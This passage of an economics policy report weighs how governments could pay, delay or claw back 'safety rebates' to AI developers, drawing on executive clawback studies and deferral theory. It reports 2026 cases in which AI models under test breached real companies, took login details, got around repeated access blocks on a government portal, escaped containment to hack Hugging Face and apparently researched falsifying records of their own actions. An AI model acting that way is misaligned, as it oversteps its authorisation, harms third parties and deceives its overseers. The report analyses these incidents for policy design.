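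The $6 million calculation still holds, because it assumes only that Firm A prefers more money to less. But a state should not expect any extra effort from paying early. By that calculation, a firm that will lose $100 million if its model fails has the same reason to take care as a firm that will receive $100 million if its model stays safe, apart from interest and the risk that one side doesn't pay. Paying early could instead help a laboratory short of cash do safety work that it couldn't otherwise afford. For a developer with plenty of cash, the payment is just an interest-free loan of $100 million, which costs the state $5 million a year at 5 percent interest.

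### Taking back executives' pay

An executive's bonus is his own money, so a clawback might affect him as it would a teacher or a car dealer. The United States has tried this twice, first with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to return incentive pay if misconduct leads their company to restate (correct) its published accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, has to enforce the rule itself, and had brought only 14 cases by 2012.

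The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 barred US stock exchanges from listing companies without a clawback policy and left the details to the SEC, which proposed a rule in 2015 and adopted it in 2022. If a company restates its accounts, it must recover any excess incentive pay that its executive officers received in the previous three financial years, whoever was at fault. An executive who received a $1 million bonus but would have earned $600,000 under the corrected accounts must return $400,000, even if a junior accountant made the mistake.

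British regulators set broader grounds for reclaiming bonuses. Banks had to be able to reclaim bonuses awarded from January 2015 for at least seven years, later extended to ten for senior managers under investigation. A bank can act if there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or serious error by the banker, or if the bank or the banker's unit suffers a serious failure of risk management. The American rule needs no judgement about blame, but it covers only false accounts, so a bank that accurately reported a disastrous loan book would not trigger it. The British rule is closer to what a state would want for AI, though somebody has to decide what counts as a serious failure.

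Most of the research concerns American companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the SEC's rule took effect. Researchers can compare these companies with those that had no clawbacks, but the companies that chose them may have differed in other ways.

Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, collected the clawback terms of large and medium-sized US companies outside finance. The share of these companies with a clawback rose from about 12 percent in 2007 to 45 percent in 2013. They scored each policy on the kinds of pay and employees it covered, how far it obliged the company to recover the money, how many years it reached back, and which events triggered it. They counted a policy as strong if it scored above the median for its year. They then matched 249 companies with strong clawbacks to 249 similar companies with weak ones.

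Companies that adopted strong clawbacks misstated their accounts in 10.7 percent of years before adoption and 4.5 percent afterwards. Among companies with weak clawbacks, the figure rose from 12.2 to 14.5 percent. Auditors also reported fewer serious weaknesses in internal controls at the companies with strong clawbacks and charged them relatively less, which suggests that the fall in misstatements did not come only from executives becoming more reluctant to admit to them. Erkens and colleagues found no detectable difference between having a weak clawback and having none, and they conclude that companies adopt weak clawbacks as window dressing.

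Strong clawback terms may not fully explain the better results. A chief executive under a strong clawback can lose money over a subordinate's mistake, and would normally want higher pay in return. But chief executives' pay at these companies fell by about $1.2 million relative to companies with weak clawbacks. Erkens and colleagues take this as a sign that the companies with strong clawbacks were also reducing the risk of mistakes in other ways, such as closer board oversight. The same problem would arise if AI developers could choose between strict and lenient rebate terms. Those that chose strict terms might well have better safety records, but many of them would have been careful anyway.

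### Cutting research to protect a bonus

Executives can raise reported profit by making optimistic accounting judgements, for example about how many customers will pay their bills, or by changing what the company does, for example by cancelling a research project. An optimistic judgement may later force a restatement and cost the executives their bonuses, but cancelling the project will not, because the accounts remain accurate.

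Lilian Chan and three colleagues found in 2015 that after companies adopted clawbacks, their managers cut spending on research, advertising and general overheads to boost short-term profit. Biddle, Chan and Joo (2020), in *Clawback Adoptions, Managerial Compensation Incentives, Capital Investment Mix and Efficiency*, compared companies that made 136 adoptions between 2005 and 2012 with similar companies. Where performance-related pay made up much of executives' income, companies moved money from research into equipment and buildings after adopting a clawback. Accounting rules give them a reason to do this, because the whole cost of research usually reduces profit in the year the company spends it, while the cost of a building is spread over the years of its use. Biddle and colleagues found that the shift left companies spending too little on research, given their opportunities. The effect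 disappeared when they repeated the analysis as if each clawback had started two or three years earlier, which suggests that it was not just an older trend.

Babenko and colleagues found that companies with clawbacks cut both research and capital spending, and that their performance became less volatile. They argue that executives were avoiding the risks that might lead to a clawback. Biddle and colleagues also found that research spending fell, but they found no significant change in volatility, and they point out that Babenko and colleagues did not use a matched comparison group. It is unsettled whether the companies also became more cautious.

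Too much caution hurts shareholders, but it might benefit the public if a developer that feared a clawback postponed releasing an AI model it did not understand. The loss of research is more worrying, because safety research costs money now and brings returns slowly, if at all, which makes it easy to cut. A pay clawback based on financial results could lead an AI developer's executives to do less of the work that a safety rebate is meant to encourage.

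Executives may also respond by emphasizing figures the clawback doesn't cover. According to Biddle and colleagues, one study found that companies with clawbacks more often publish poor-quality profit figures that don't follow standard accounting rules. Critics of the research suspect that managers also avoid restatements, and others say that boards rarely enforce a clawback even after a restatement, much like the officials in Ohio.

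Firm A would have more room for this than an accountant does. Outside auditors examine a company's accounts every year, but nobody regularly checks whether a developer has found all the harm its model has done. If the trigger is a reported incident, Firm A can reduce its risk of recapture by looking less hard for incidents or writing its incident policy so that few events qualify. The state could reduce this temptation by making failure to keep records a trigger too, as the hydrogen credit does with its annual report, or by taking back less from a firm that reports an incident promptly.

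### Transocean's safety bonuses

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean, and started one of the worst oil spills in history. The following year, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, and its executives received safety bonuses. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

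The company based the safety part of the bonus on its rate of recorded injuries and on a measure of how severe its incidents could have been. An injury rate is a sensible way to find out whether employees are working safely from day to day, but it says little about the chance of a disaster. The standard American measure divides the number of recordable injuries by the hours worked and multiplies the result by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A company with 20,000 employees works about 40 million hours a year, so eleven deaths raise its rate by

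11 × 200,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.055.

The formula counts a death the same as a sprain that needs medical treatment. If the firm's injury rate is normally 1, the deaths raise it to about 1.06, and eleven fewer such sprains elsewhere would offset the increase.

AI developers could easily collect rebates on measures of this kind. Firm A might qualify by showing that its model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests in a standard test. That result is useful, but the score would be the same if one of the model's other answers helped someone shut down a hospital. A higher pass mark would not solve this problem. The state needs a separate trigger for the worst failures, so that Firm A earns the rebate on its test score but loses it after a disaster, whatever the score. Transocean's bonus had no such trigger, and its executives returned the money voluntarily.

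### Firms that would rather not claim

A firm that may have to repay a rebate values it at less than its face value. If Firm A has a 10 percent chance of losing the whole $100 million, the rebate is worth about $90 million to it. At a 40 percent chance, it is worth about $60 million. These figures ignore interest and the cost of claiming.

A careful firm could face a 40 percent chance of recapture even if its chance of a serious incident is only 4 percent, because the state might take the money back when it shouldn't. For example, it might treat a minor fault as a serious failure or blame the model for somebody else's mistake. The next table assumes that Firm A is careful.

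| | Fairly clear trigger | Vague trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state wrongly takes the money back, if Firm A has no serious incident | 6.25% | 37.5% |
| Total chance that Firm A loses the rebate | 10% | 40% |
| What the rebate is worth to Firm A | $90 million | $60 million |
| Most that the threat can persuade Firm A to spend on care | $5.6 million | $3.75 million |

The last row falls because a firm that may lose its money anyway has less to gain by being careful. If *q* is the chance of wrongful recapture, the original $6 million falls to $6 million × (1 − *q*). A vague trigger therefore makes the rebate less attractive and weakens the incentive to be careful for firms that still claim it.

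Suppose the safety work needed to qualify costs Firm A $70 million, and it would not do the work without the rebate. With a 10 percent chance of recapture, Firm A gains $20 million on average. At 40 percent it expects to lose $10 million, so it neither applies nor does the work. A rival that had already planned the same work has no extra cost to cover, so it would claim the rebate in either case. The risk of recapture thus deters the firms whose behaviour the rebate would have changed, and the state ends up paying firms that would have done the work anyway.

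The state could offer a larger rebate. At a 40 percent chance of recapture, a rebate of about $117 million would just cover Firm A's costs. The state would expect to get 40 percent of this back, so its average cost would still be about $70 million. However, if Firm A had a failure, it would have to return the $117 million after spending $70 million on safety work, which a small laboratory might not survive. The state could instead let the rebate vest over time. Under the five-year schedule for investment credits, Firm A would have to return only $60 million after a failure in the third year, so even at a 40 percent chance the rebate would be worth $76 million and Firm A would apply. But the smaller threat would justify less spending on care.

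The experiments also provide some evidence on how many people accept such offers. In Chicago Heights, 87 percent of eligible maths teachers joined in the first year and 93 percent in the second. But they signed up before they knew whether they would be paid in advance, and the alternative was no bonus. The dealers, by contrast, kept their usual bonus if they declined prepayment. Of 1,227 dealers, only 294 (24 percent) accepted, while 336 refused and 597 never replied. Most workers in Ferraro and Tracy's experiment also preferred to receive their bonus afterwards.

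The dealers' reluctance may have little to do with fear of losing money. Managers told Pierce and colleagues that many did not want the accounting trouble that came with prepayment, and take-up varied widely by region, apparently because some sales representatives followed up on the invitation more energetically than others. The dealers that never replied were also much smaller, selling about 31 cars a month compared with 48 for those that took part. Small AI developers have few accountants and lawyers to spare, so they too may ignore a complicated rebate, even if recapture is unlikely.

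## How long should a safety rebate stay at risk?

A careless developer may go years without an incident, so the longer a rebate stays at risk, the better it separates careful firms from lucky ones. Waiting has a drawback, though, because a firm usually needs cash more urgently than a government does. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) worked out how long to wait before paying someone whose results appear only later. They had fund managers, loan officers and chief executives in mind, but a state that pays an AI developer for safety faces the same choice.

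### What the state gains and loses by waiting

In the model, a firm chooses once, at the start, between careful and careless work, and the state can't see which it chose. The state promises a payment that depends on what it observes afterwards. The firm can lose the payment but never owes anything beyond it, so the model fits a retained payment most closely. *Only time will tell* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the cheapest way to reward care is to pay only for the record that most strongly suggests care. When the state can observe only whether a failure has happened, that is a record with no failures.

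How much a clean record tells the state depends on how much more likely a careful firm is to have one:

information after *t* years = 1 − (chance that a careless firm has a clean record) / (chance that a careful firm has one).

On the first day every firm has a clean record, so information is 0. It approaches 1 as a careless firm's chance of avoiding failure shrinks towards nothing. The figure is also the share of the rebate's value that a firm gives up by being careless, so care pays if

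value of the rebate to a careful firm × information > cost of care.

Firm A has a 96 percent chance of getting through the at-risk period if it is careful and a 90 percent chance if it is careless. Information at the end of the period is therefore 1 − 90/96, or 6.25 percent. The $100 million rebate is worth $96 million on average to a careful firm, and 6.25 percent of that is $6 million, the same limit on spending on care as before.

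Better information allows a smaller rebate. To justify spending $10 million on care, the rebate has to be worth $160 million to the firm when information is 6.25 percent, but only $20 million when it is 50 percent.

The cost of waiting comes from the difference between two discount rates. Suppose a developer short of cash discounts future money at 15 percent a year and the state discounts it at 5 percent. Call the gap *r*, here 0.1. To give the firm something worth $1 today by paying after five years, the state has to spend about $1.65 in today's money. After *t* years the figure is exp(*rt*), so the state's total cost is

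cost of care × exp(*rt*) / information after *t* years.

Information grows quickly in percentage terms at first, because it starts from zero, and then slows down. The cost of delay grows at a constant rate *r*. The state should wait until the growth rate of information falls to *r*, then pay the rebate.

### The best wait when failure rates are constant

A firm's failure rate is its chance per unit of time of having a failure, given that it has had none so far. If the rate stays constant at *h* a year, the chance of a clean record after *t* years is exp(−*ht*). Let *D* be the careless firm's failure rate minus the careful firm's. Then

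information = 1 − exp(−*Dt*).

Failures are evidence about a firm's care only to the extent that careful and careless firms fail at different rates. If the rates are equal, the state can't learn anything about care from even a long run of failures.

Information grows at a yearly rate of *D* / (exp(*Dt*) − 1). Setting this equal to *r* gives exp(*Dt*) = 1 + *D*/*r*, and therefore

best wait = ln(1 + *D*/*r*) / *D*.

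At that date information equals *D* / (*D* + *r*), so when the firm starts work, the rebate has to be worth

cost of care × (1 + *r*/*D*).

The general rule comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, and these two formulas were derived for this report by applying it to constant failure rates. The table uses made-up rates and assumes that careful work costs the firm $10 million more than careless work.

| *D* (gap in yearly failure rates) | *r* (gap in discount rates) | Best wait | What the rebate must be worth to the firm today | Cost to the state today |
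|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 years | $12 million | $17 million |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 5.5 years | $15 million | $26 million |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.6 years | $25 million | $54 million |
| 0.013 (Firm A, over five years) | 0.1 | 9.4 years | $87 million | About $220 million |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 years | About $1 billion | About $2.7 billion |

The cash the state promises is larger than the promise's value to the firm at the start. In the second row, suppose a careful firm's failure rate is 0.05 a year and a careless firm's is 0.25. The state promises to pay $45 million after five and a half years if there has been no failure. A careful firm has a 76 percent chance of collecting, so at a discount rate of 15 percent a year, compounded continuously, the promise is worth $15 million to it at the start. A careless firm has a 25 percent chance, so the promise is worth $5 million to it. The $10 million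 difference just covers the cost of care.

The second and third rows differ only in the firm's impatience, *r*. When *r* triples, the best waiting period falls by more than half, but the state's cost doubles. Delayed payment is therefore an expensive way to motivate a cash-poor start-up, however much the firm cares about safety.

The last row describes a rare disaster. A careless firm has one more failure per thousand years than a careful one, so the rebate has to be worth about $1 billion to justify $10 million of care. Waiting longer doesn't solve this. If the state waits 20 years instead of 10, information roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 percent, but the cost of delay multiplies by 2.7. With constant failure rates, the best wait is never longer than 1/*r*, however rare the failure. That limit is 10 years when *r* is 0.1 and a little over three years when it is 0.3.

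The worst AI accidents, if they can happen at all, are probably rare enough for this row to apply. A rebate that depends on their absence would then have to be enormous to have much effect. The state could instead tie the rebate to avoiding more frequent events that tend to precede a disaster, such as a breach of a testing environment or a failed safeguard. That raises *D*, but it also gives the firm a reason to improve its record on those events without making the model safer.

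This makes the existing US recapture periods of three, five and ten years look less carefully chosen. With *r* at 0.1, three years would be the best wait if *D* were about 0.7, five years if it were about 0.25, and ten years only if it were close to zero. Nobody seems to have estimated anything like *D* for any of these credits, so their recapture periods are a weak precedent for AI.

### When failure rates change

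A new model may be most dangerous in its first months, when users try everything, or its worst flaw may stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that an employer learns nothing from a period in which careful and careless workers are equally likely to fail. When their failure rates differ therefore matters as much as how much they differ.

If *D* is 0.5 for the first two years after release and zero afterwards, and *r* is 0.1, the state should pay after exactly two years, with a rebate worth about $16 million to the firm. Waiting a third year would add a cost without providing any new information.

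Now suppose that careful and careless work look identical for three years, and then *D* rises to 0.5. The state should wait 6.6 years. The rebate still needs to be worth only $12 million to the firm, but the three uninformative years raise the state's cost from $17 million to $23 million. Either pattern seems possible for AI models, and the record is too limited to choose between them.

Hoffmann and colleagues also treat information that arrives at fixed dates, which suits a yearly evaluation. If a careful firm has a 95 percent chance of passing each year and a careless one has a 75 percent chance, the best wait is five years, and the rebate has to be worth about $14 million. The firm collects only if it passes all five times, so a careful firm has about a 23 percent chance of losing the whole rebate.

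### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the firm accepts whatever the state offers. Many developers have more valuable work for their engineers, and some would refuse a small rebate. If Firm A wouldn't take part for less than $30 million, the second row of the table would change. The state would have to offer $30 million in any case, which is twice what it needed for incentives alone. It could therefore rely on weaker information, and the best wait would fall from 5.5 years to two, at a cost to the state of about $37 million.

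Paying $15 million up front while keeping the original promise of a later payment worth another $15 million would cost $41 million. Hoffmann and colleagues show that this kind of split is usually wasteful, because the up-front part provides no incentive. A generous rebate should generally stay at risk for less time than a stingy one, though a legislature worried about giving away public money would probably choose the opposite.

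The model also assumes that the state sticks to the agreed payment schedule. Once the firm has finished its work, delaying payment can't make that work any more careful. Both sides would then gain from replacing the later payment with a smaller immediate one, because the firm is more impatient than the state. If the firm expects such a deal, it has less reason to be careful while doing the work. Intel and the Commerce Department had other motives when they dropped the milestones from Intel's grant, but their agreement showed how easily two willing parties can bring a payment forward.

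In the simplest version, the firm doesn't mind risk and makes only one choice. But a small laboratory would mind a great deal if one piece of bad luck lost it $45 million. Developers also keep monitoring and repairing a model after release, so the state has to motivate care throughout the at-risk period as well as before it.

Under recapture or clawback, the firm has the use of the money from the start, so a long at-risk period costs it much less unless it has to set cash aside or buy a bond. The state can therefore set a longer period. However, the firm's impatience weakens the threat of repayment. To a firm that discounts at 15 percent, having to repay $100 million in five years is like losing about $47 million today.

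Finally, the state can pay for information instead of waiting for it. If an inspector could raise *D* from 0.2 to 0.5 by searching the firm's records, the state's cost would fall from $26 million to $17 million, so the inspection would be worth up to about $9 million.

### Why strict minimum periods backfire

A government can also set a minimum at-risk period for payments that others make. British regulators, for example, require banks to defer bankers' bonuses for three to seven years. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) modeled such rules in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. In their model, moderate rules sometimes make banks more careful, but sufficiently strict rules always make them less careful.

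Part of the reason is that a later payment is worth less to the firm. The promise of $45 million after five and a half years was just enough to justify spending $10 million on care. If the state pays the same $45 million after ten years, the promise justifies spending only about $5.3 million, because the firm discounts the money more heavily and even a careful firm is more likely to have had an accident by then.

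A bank can respond by promising a larger bonus, but a larger bonus costs more to defer. If a manager's care costs her $1 million, with *D* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.1, shareholders can obtain that care for about $2.6 million in today's money when there is no minimum deferral period. A minimum of ten years raises the cost to $3.1 million, 15 years to $4.7 million and 20 years to $7.5 million. If the care is worth $4 million to shareholders, they stop paying for it once the minimum passes about 13 years. Strict deferral therefore works like a tax on care, because a bank that wants no care from its managers promises no bonus and the rule costs it nothing. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, care falls towards zero as the minimum period grows.

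Moderate rules work best when managers have attractive offers elsewhere. Competition then sets how much their pay must be worth, and shareholders can get more care only by making that pay depend on a longer record. A slightly longer minimum period affects only the banks that wanted little care. When managers have poor alternatives, even a small increase in that period may help or do harm, depending on how information about their work arrives.

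Also requiring banks to claw back deferred bonuses changes nothing in the model, since shareholders already make those bonuses depend on the bank's survival. But shareholders who face a long deferral rule may shift some pay into fixed salary, which the rule doesn't cover. In an article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, Hoffmann and colleagues call badly designed pay a symptom of banks' taste for risk. They would first require shareholders to put in more of their own money, and use deferral rules only if that requirement is unavailable.

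Unlike the banking regulator, a state that pays a safety rebate can raise the rebate when it lengthens the at-risk period. That may not happen if a legislature sets the period and someone else sets the budget. If a law kept every rebate at risk for 20 years and the budget stayed the same, the agency would get less care for its money, and the firms most in need of cash would be the first to stop applying.

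### How soon AI incidents come to light

The formula treats every failure as visible as soon as it happens. Three cases from 2026 show that this is far from true. In each, AI models reached real computer systems while their developers were testing or evaluating them.

| | Claude models (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) | OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known breach | April | May | 18 June |
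| Developer found out | 24 July | July | August |
| Developer told those affected | From 27 July | Date not public | 10 September |
| Public found out | 30 July | 18 September | Later in September |

Anthropic began looking for breaches by its models only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found breaches of three organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In the most serious case, a Claude model took login details from a company and reached several hundred rows of its live data. Neither Anthropic nor any of the organisations had noticed the breaches (O'Neill and Ghaffary, *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months, but Anthropic found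 it within a few days of starting to search.

The testing company Irregular told Google at the end of July that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google believed it did not have to tell the public, because Gemini's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped the model. It confirmed the breaches on 18 September (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026), after the Wall Street Journal had reported them (The Brussels Times, *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). If a rebate could be recaptured only after the developer publicly announced a failure, Google might have kept it.

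In the Australian case, part of the delay came after the developer found out. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around repeated blocks on the portal and reached non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in an August review and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's published reporting framework has a "Slow Track" for incidents that affect a third party, so some delay is by design.

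These delays last a few months, which hardly changes the best at-risk period. If the state learns of every failure four months late, it should wait four months longer. In the second row of the first table, that raises the best wait from 5.5 years to 5.8 and the state's cost from $26 million to about $27 million.

Failures that nobody finds do much more damage. If half of all failures stay hidden, whether the firm is careful or careless, *D* falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The best wait rises to 6.9 years, the required rebate rises from $15 million to $20 million, and the state's cost rises to $40 million. The state would therefore do better to make developers search their records regularly than to add a year or two to the at-risk period. Anthropic's search suggests that regular reviews might be cheap, at least for tests where the company keeps full transcripts.

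The three cases can't show how long delays could become, because an incident from 2026 that stays hidden until 2029 isn't in anyone's data yet. All three were also break-ins that logs recorded. When a customer misuses a released model, or the model's bad advice slowly does harm, the developer may have no log of the result.

Even a short delay in reporting a failure near the end of the at-risk period can determine whether a firm keeps its rebate. Suppose Firm A's rebate is at risk until January 2032 and its model breaks into a company's network on 10 December 2031. If Firm A were as slow to report the breach as OpenAI was in Australia, the victim would hear of it in early March 2032. Firm A would lose the rebate if the agreement went by the date of the breach, but keep it if the agreement went by the date of the report.

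Counting the date of the breach makes more sense than counting the date it is reported, since a firm can choose when to report but usually not when a failure happens. The state would then need a further period, perhaps a year, to act on incidents from before the deadline. Any retained payment or bond would have to last until the end of that period.

### Retired models and published weights

An at-risk period of five or ten years may outlast the model it covers. Once a developer switches a model off, it can cause no new incidents on the developer's own computers, so the state learns nothing more from a clean record.

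Suppose *D* is 0.2 and the developer retires the model after 18 months. Information stops growing at 26 percent, so the state should pay then, after allowing time for late discoveries. The rebate would have to be worth about $39 million to the firm to justify spending $10 million on care, compared with $15 million for a model that stayed in use. Keeping the money at risk for another four years would make the rebate more expensive without making the firm more careful.

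Ending the at-risk period at retirement also gives a firm a reason to withdraw a troublesome model early, which is good as long as the firm can't redeploy it under a new name. If the rebate instead followed the firm from one model to the next, the at-risk period could be long, but the state would have to decide whether a failure in a later model should affect the rebate for an earlier one.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Because the developer can't recall the copies, the model remains dangerous after the developer retires it, so the rebate should stay at risk after retirement.

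The developer in Hoffmann and colleagues' theory makes a single choice about how much care to take. Published weights fit that assumption better than a model on a company's own servers does, because the developer can do little after publication and so takes nearly all of its care before release. But failures are harder to find, since the developer has no transcripts of what strangers do with their copies, and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. If the state learned of only one failure in ten, *D* would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. The best wait would rise from 5.5 years to about nine, and the rebate would have to be worth $60 million instead of $15 million. For a developer that publishes its weights, the money is probably better spent on a strict check before release than on a long wait afterwards.

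### One end date or gradual vesting?

The state can keep the whole rebate at risk until one final date, or it can let the money vest in steps. Hoffmann and colleagues find that when both parties are risk-neutral, a single payment date is best if the firm would accept the terms anyway, and at most two are needed if it would otherwise refuse. The second date is useful when information arrives in bursts, for example if there is a thorough audit in the fifth year. The state would then make an early payment to attract the firm and a later one that depends on the audit.

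The threat of losing the rebate is greatest when all of it vests on one date. Firm A's chance of an incident over five years is 4 percent if it is careful and 10 percent if it is careless, which correspond to constant failure rates of about 0.008 and 0.021 a year. The next table applies those rates to three ways of vesting $100 million over the five years, ignoring interest.

| Schedule | Most that the threat can persuade Firm A to spend on care | Amount still at risk in the final month | Gain from making an incident appear two months later than it was |
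|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at risk until the end | $6 million | $100 million | $100 million if the delay crosses the end date, otherwise nothing |
| A fifth vests each year | $3.7 million | $20 million | $20 million if the delay crosses an anniversary, otherwise nothing |
| The rebate vests evenly, month by month | About $3.1 million | Less than $2 million | About $3.3 million at any time |

To get back to $6 million of care with yearly vesting, the state would have to raise the rebate from $100 million to about $163 million.

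The single end date also keeps the whole rebate at risk for as long as the firm has work left to do. In the fifth year, a careless firm is about 1.3 percentage points more likely to have an incident than a careful one. With the whole rebate still at risk, Firm A has a reason to spend up to about $1.3 million on monitoring its model that year. If only a fifth is still at risk, it has a reason to spend only up to about $250,000.

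But a single date gives developers a reason to conceal late failures. A developer that discovers a breach in the last weeks could save $100 million by calling it harmless until the deadline has passed, or by recording a later date for it. Monthly vesting removes most of that incentive and makes disputes over the exact date of a failure much less important.

Gradual vesting is also easier on firms that can't afford to lose everything. Hoffmann and colleagues extend their model to cases where the employer can pay only a limited amount at one time or the worker dislikes risk. In these cases, the employer should spread the payments over more dates and also reward some imperfect records. However, the standard for payment should rise with time. A weak record may deserve a payment in the first or second year, when little has happened and the delay has cost the state little, but the state should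 demand stronger evidence of care before releasing money it has held back for longer.

Ordinary vesting schedules apply the same condition every year and change only the amount at risk, whereas a rising standard makes the conditions stricter for later payments. For Firm A, this might mean releasing $10 million in January 2028 if the model passed its yearly evaluation, while the last $40 million in January 2032 would require five passes, no serious incident, and an independent search of the firm's records. The search would matter most for the last payment, because Firm A would have the most to gain by hiding a failure just before it.

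## How can a later AI incident be tied to a particular rebate?

Suppose Firm A's incident of July 2029 falls within the at-risk period. Before the state can take back any of the $100 million, it still has to determine whether the event counts as a failure and whether the failure was Firm A's.

### What counts as a failure

A rebate agreement could borrow its definition of an incident from one of several laws that require AI developers to report incidents. The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, covers "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same term and definition, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for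 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU AI Act: serious incident | SB 53 and RAISE Act: critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model |
| Larger harm | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment | A catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage |
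| Other events | A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |

The European definition of a serious incident is too broad to work as a trigger for clawback. Suppose the state paid Firm A because its model resisted requests for help with cyberattacks. A recruitment company then builds a tool on the model, and the tool rejects older applicants in breach of EU equality law. That could count as a serious incident, but it has nothing to do with the result the state paid for. The definition also covers harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", which leaves open how remote the connection can be.

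California's definition, by contrast, is too narrow. If a criminal used Firm A's model to shut down a hospital and ten patients died, there might be no critical safety incident, because nobody stole the model, Firm A didn't lose control of it, and fewer than 50 people died. Firm A would then keep its rebate after the kind of disaster the state had paid it to prevent. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm. Catastrophes large enough to qualify are so rare that the threat of repayment would justify very little spending on precautions. Both state laws also cover only developers of very large models, so a smaller firm with a rebate may have nothing to report.

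Deception is the only category in the state laws that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and the hardest to judge. Arnold and Llerena applied it to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The category requires that a model deceived its developer, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They found the first two conditions arguable and the third the hardest to satisfy. On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

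Sixteen days later, outside investigators published evidence that the agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions. That evidence makes the deception condition easier to satisfy, but not the catastrophe condition. A rebate agreement that used this definition would need a time limit for the state to reopen a decision when new evidence appears.

The public AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, classified the event differently. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), lists the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Software wrote at least part of the entry, so it carries little authority, but a state that tied repayment to such a monitor would have had to act on it.

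Arnold and Llerena want broad reporting rules that cover events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, or show that safety measures failed. They would keep narrow categories for more burdensome duties. Repaying $100 million is burdensome, so its trigger should cover few kinds of event, but it should not require severe harm. Firm A's agreement could name the event that the state paid to make less likely, such as "someone uses the model to break into a computer system", and set a modest threshold of harm.

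The reporting laws would help the state learn about incidents, but they wouldn't determine which ones require a developer to repay a rebate. New York's system will also accept reports from the public, so a victim could alert the state if the developer didn't. But according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a report has to contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the cause of the incident.

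### Whose failure it was

By July 2029, Firm A may have updated the model a dozen times since the evaluator tested it. The best way to find out whether the flaw existed in January 2027 is to give the old version the inputs that led to the incident. If the old version also responds harmfully, the state paid for a model that already had the flaw. If it refuses, an update probably introduced the flaw, and what Firm A owes depends on whether the agreement covers one version or every later one. A model can respond differently to the same input, so the investigators would have to repeat the test many times. They might find that the old version complied in two attempts out of 1,000 and the new one in 90.

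A customer may also have fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on the customer's own data. This can weaken safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it. Investigators can compare the customer's version with the one Firm A supplied. If only the customer's version fails, much of the blame moves to the customer, but Firm A may have sold the fine-tuning service and could have tested the result before anyone used it.

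A company that deploys the model can misconfigure it without changing the model itself. For example, a hospital might switch off the step in which a person approves each deletion, then let the model delete patient records. Firm A would blame the hospital's settings. The state would want to know whether Firm A had warned against those settings, and whether any of them were the default.

A malicious user is a weaker excuse, because many safeguards exist to stop such people. The IRS lets companies keep their carbon storage credits if a terrorist attack causes a leak, but a similar exemption for AI would excuse almost every failure of a safeguard against misuse. However, firms usually promise to stop a certain percentage of attacks, not all of them. If Firm A sold the state a model that refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, an attacker who tries 500 times should expect about five successes,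 so one successful attack doesn't show that Firm A broke its promise.

### Four rules for a single incident

The simplest rule makes Firm A repay the rebate after any qualifying incident involving its model, whoever caused it. Suppose the chance of an incident that Firm A can influence is 4 percent if it is careful and 10 percent if it is careless, and there is also a 20 percent chance of an incident it can't influence, such as one caused by a hospital's careless settings. A careful firm would then have about a 23 percent chance of losing the rebate, and a careless one 28 percent. The threat of repayment would justify spending up to $4.8 million on care, compared with $6 million if there were no incidents outside the firm's influence, and the rebate would be worth only $77 million to a careful firm.

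Under this rule the state doesn't need to investigate the cause. Firm A also has a reason to choose its customers carefully and to make dangerous settings hard to use, so the 20 percent might fall. But a developer can't supervise thousands of customers, or any of the people who use its model once it has published the weights.

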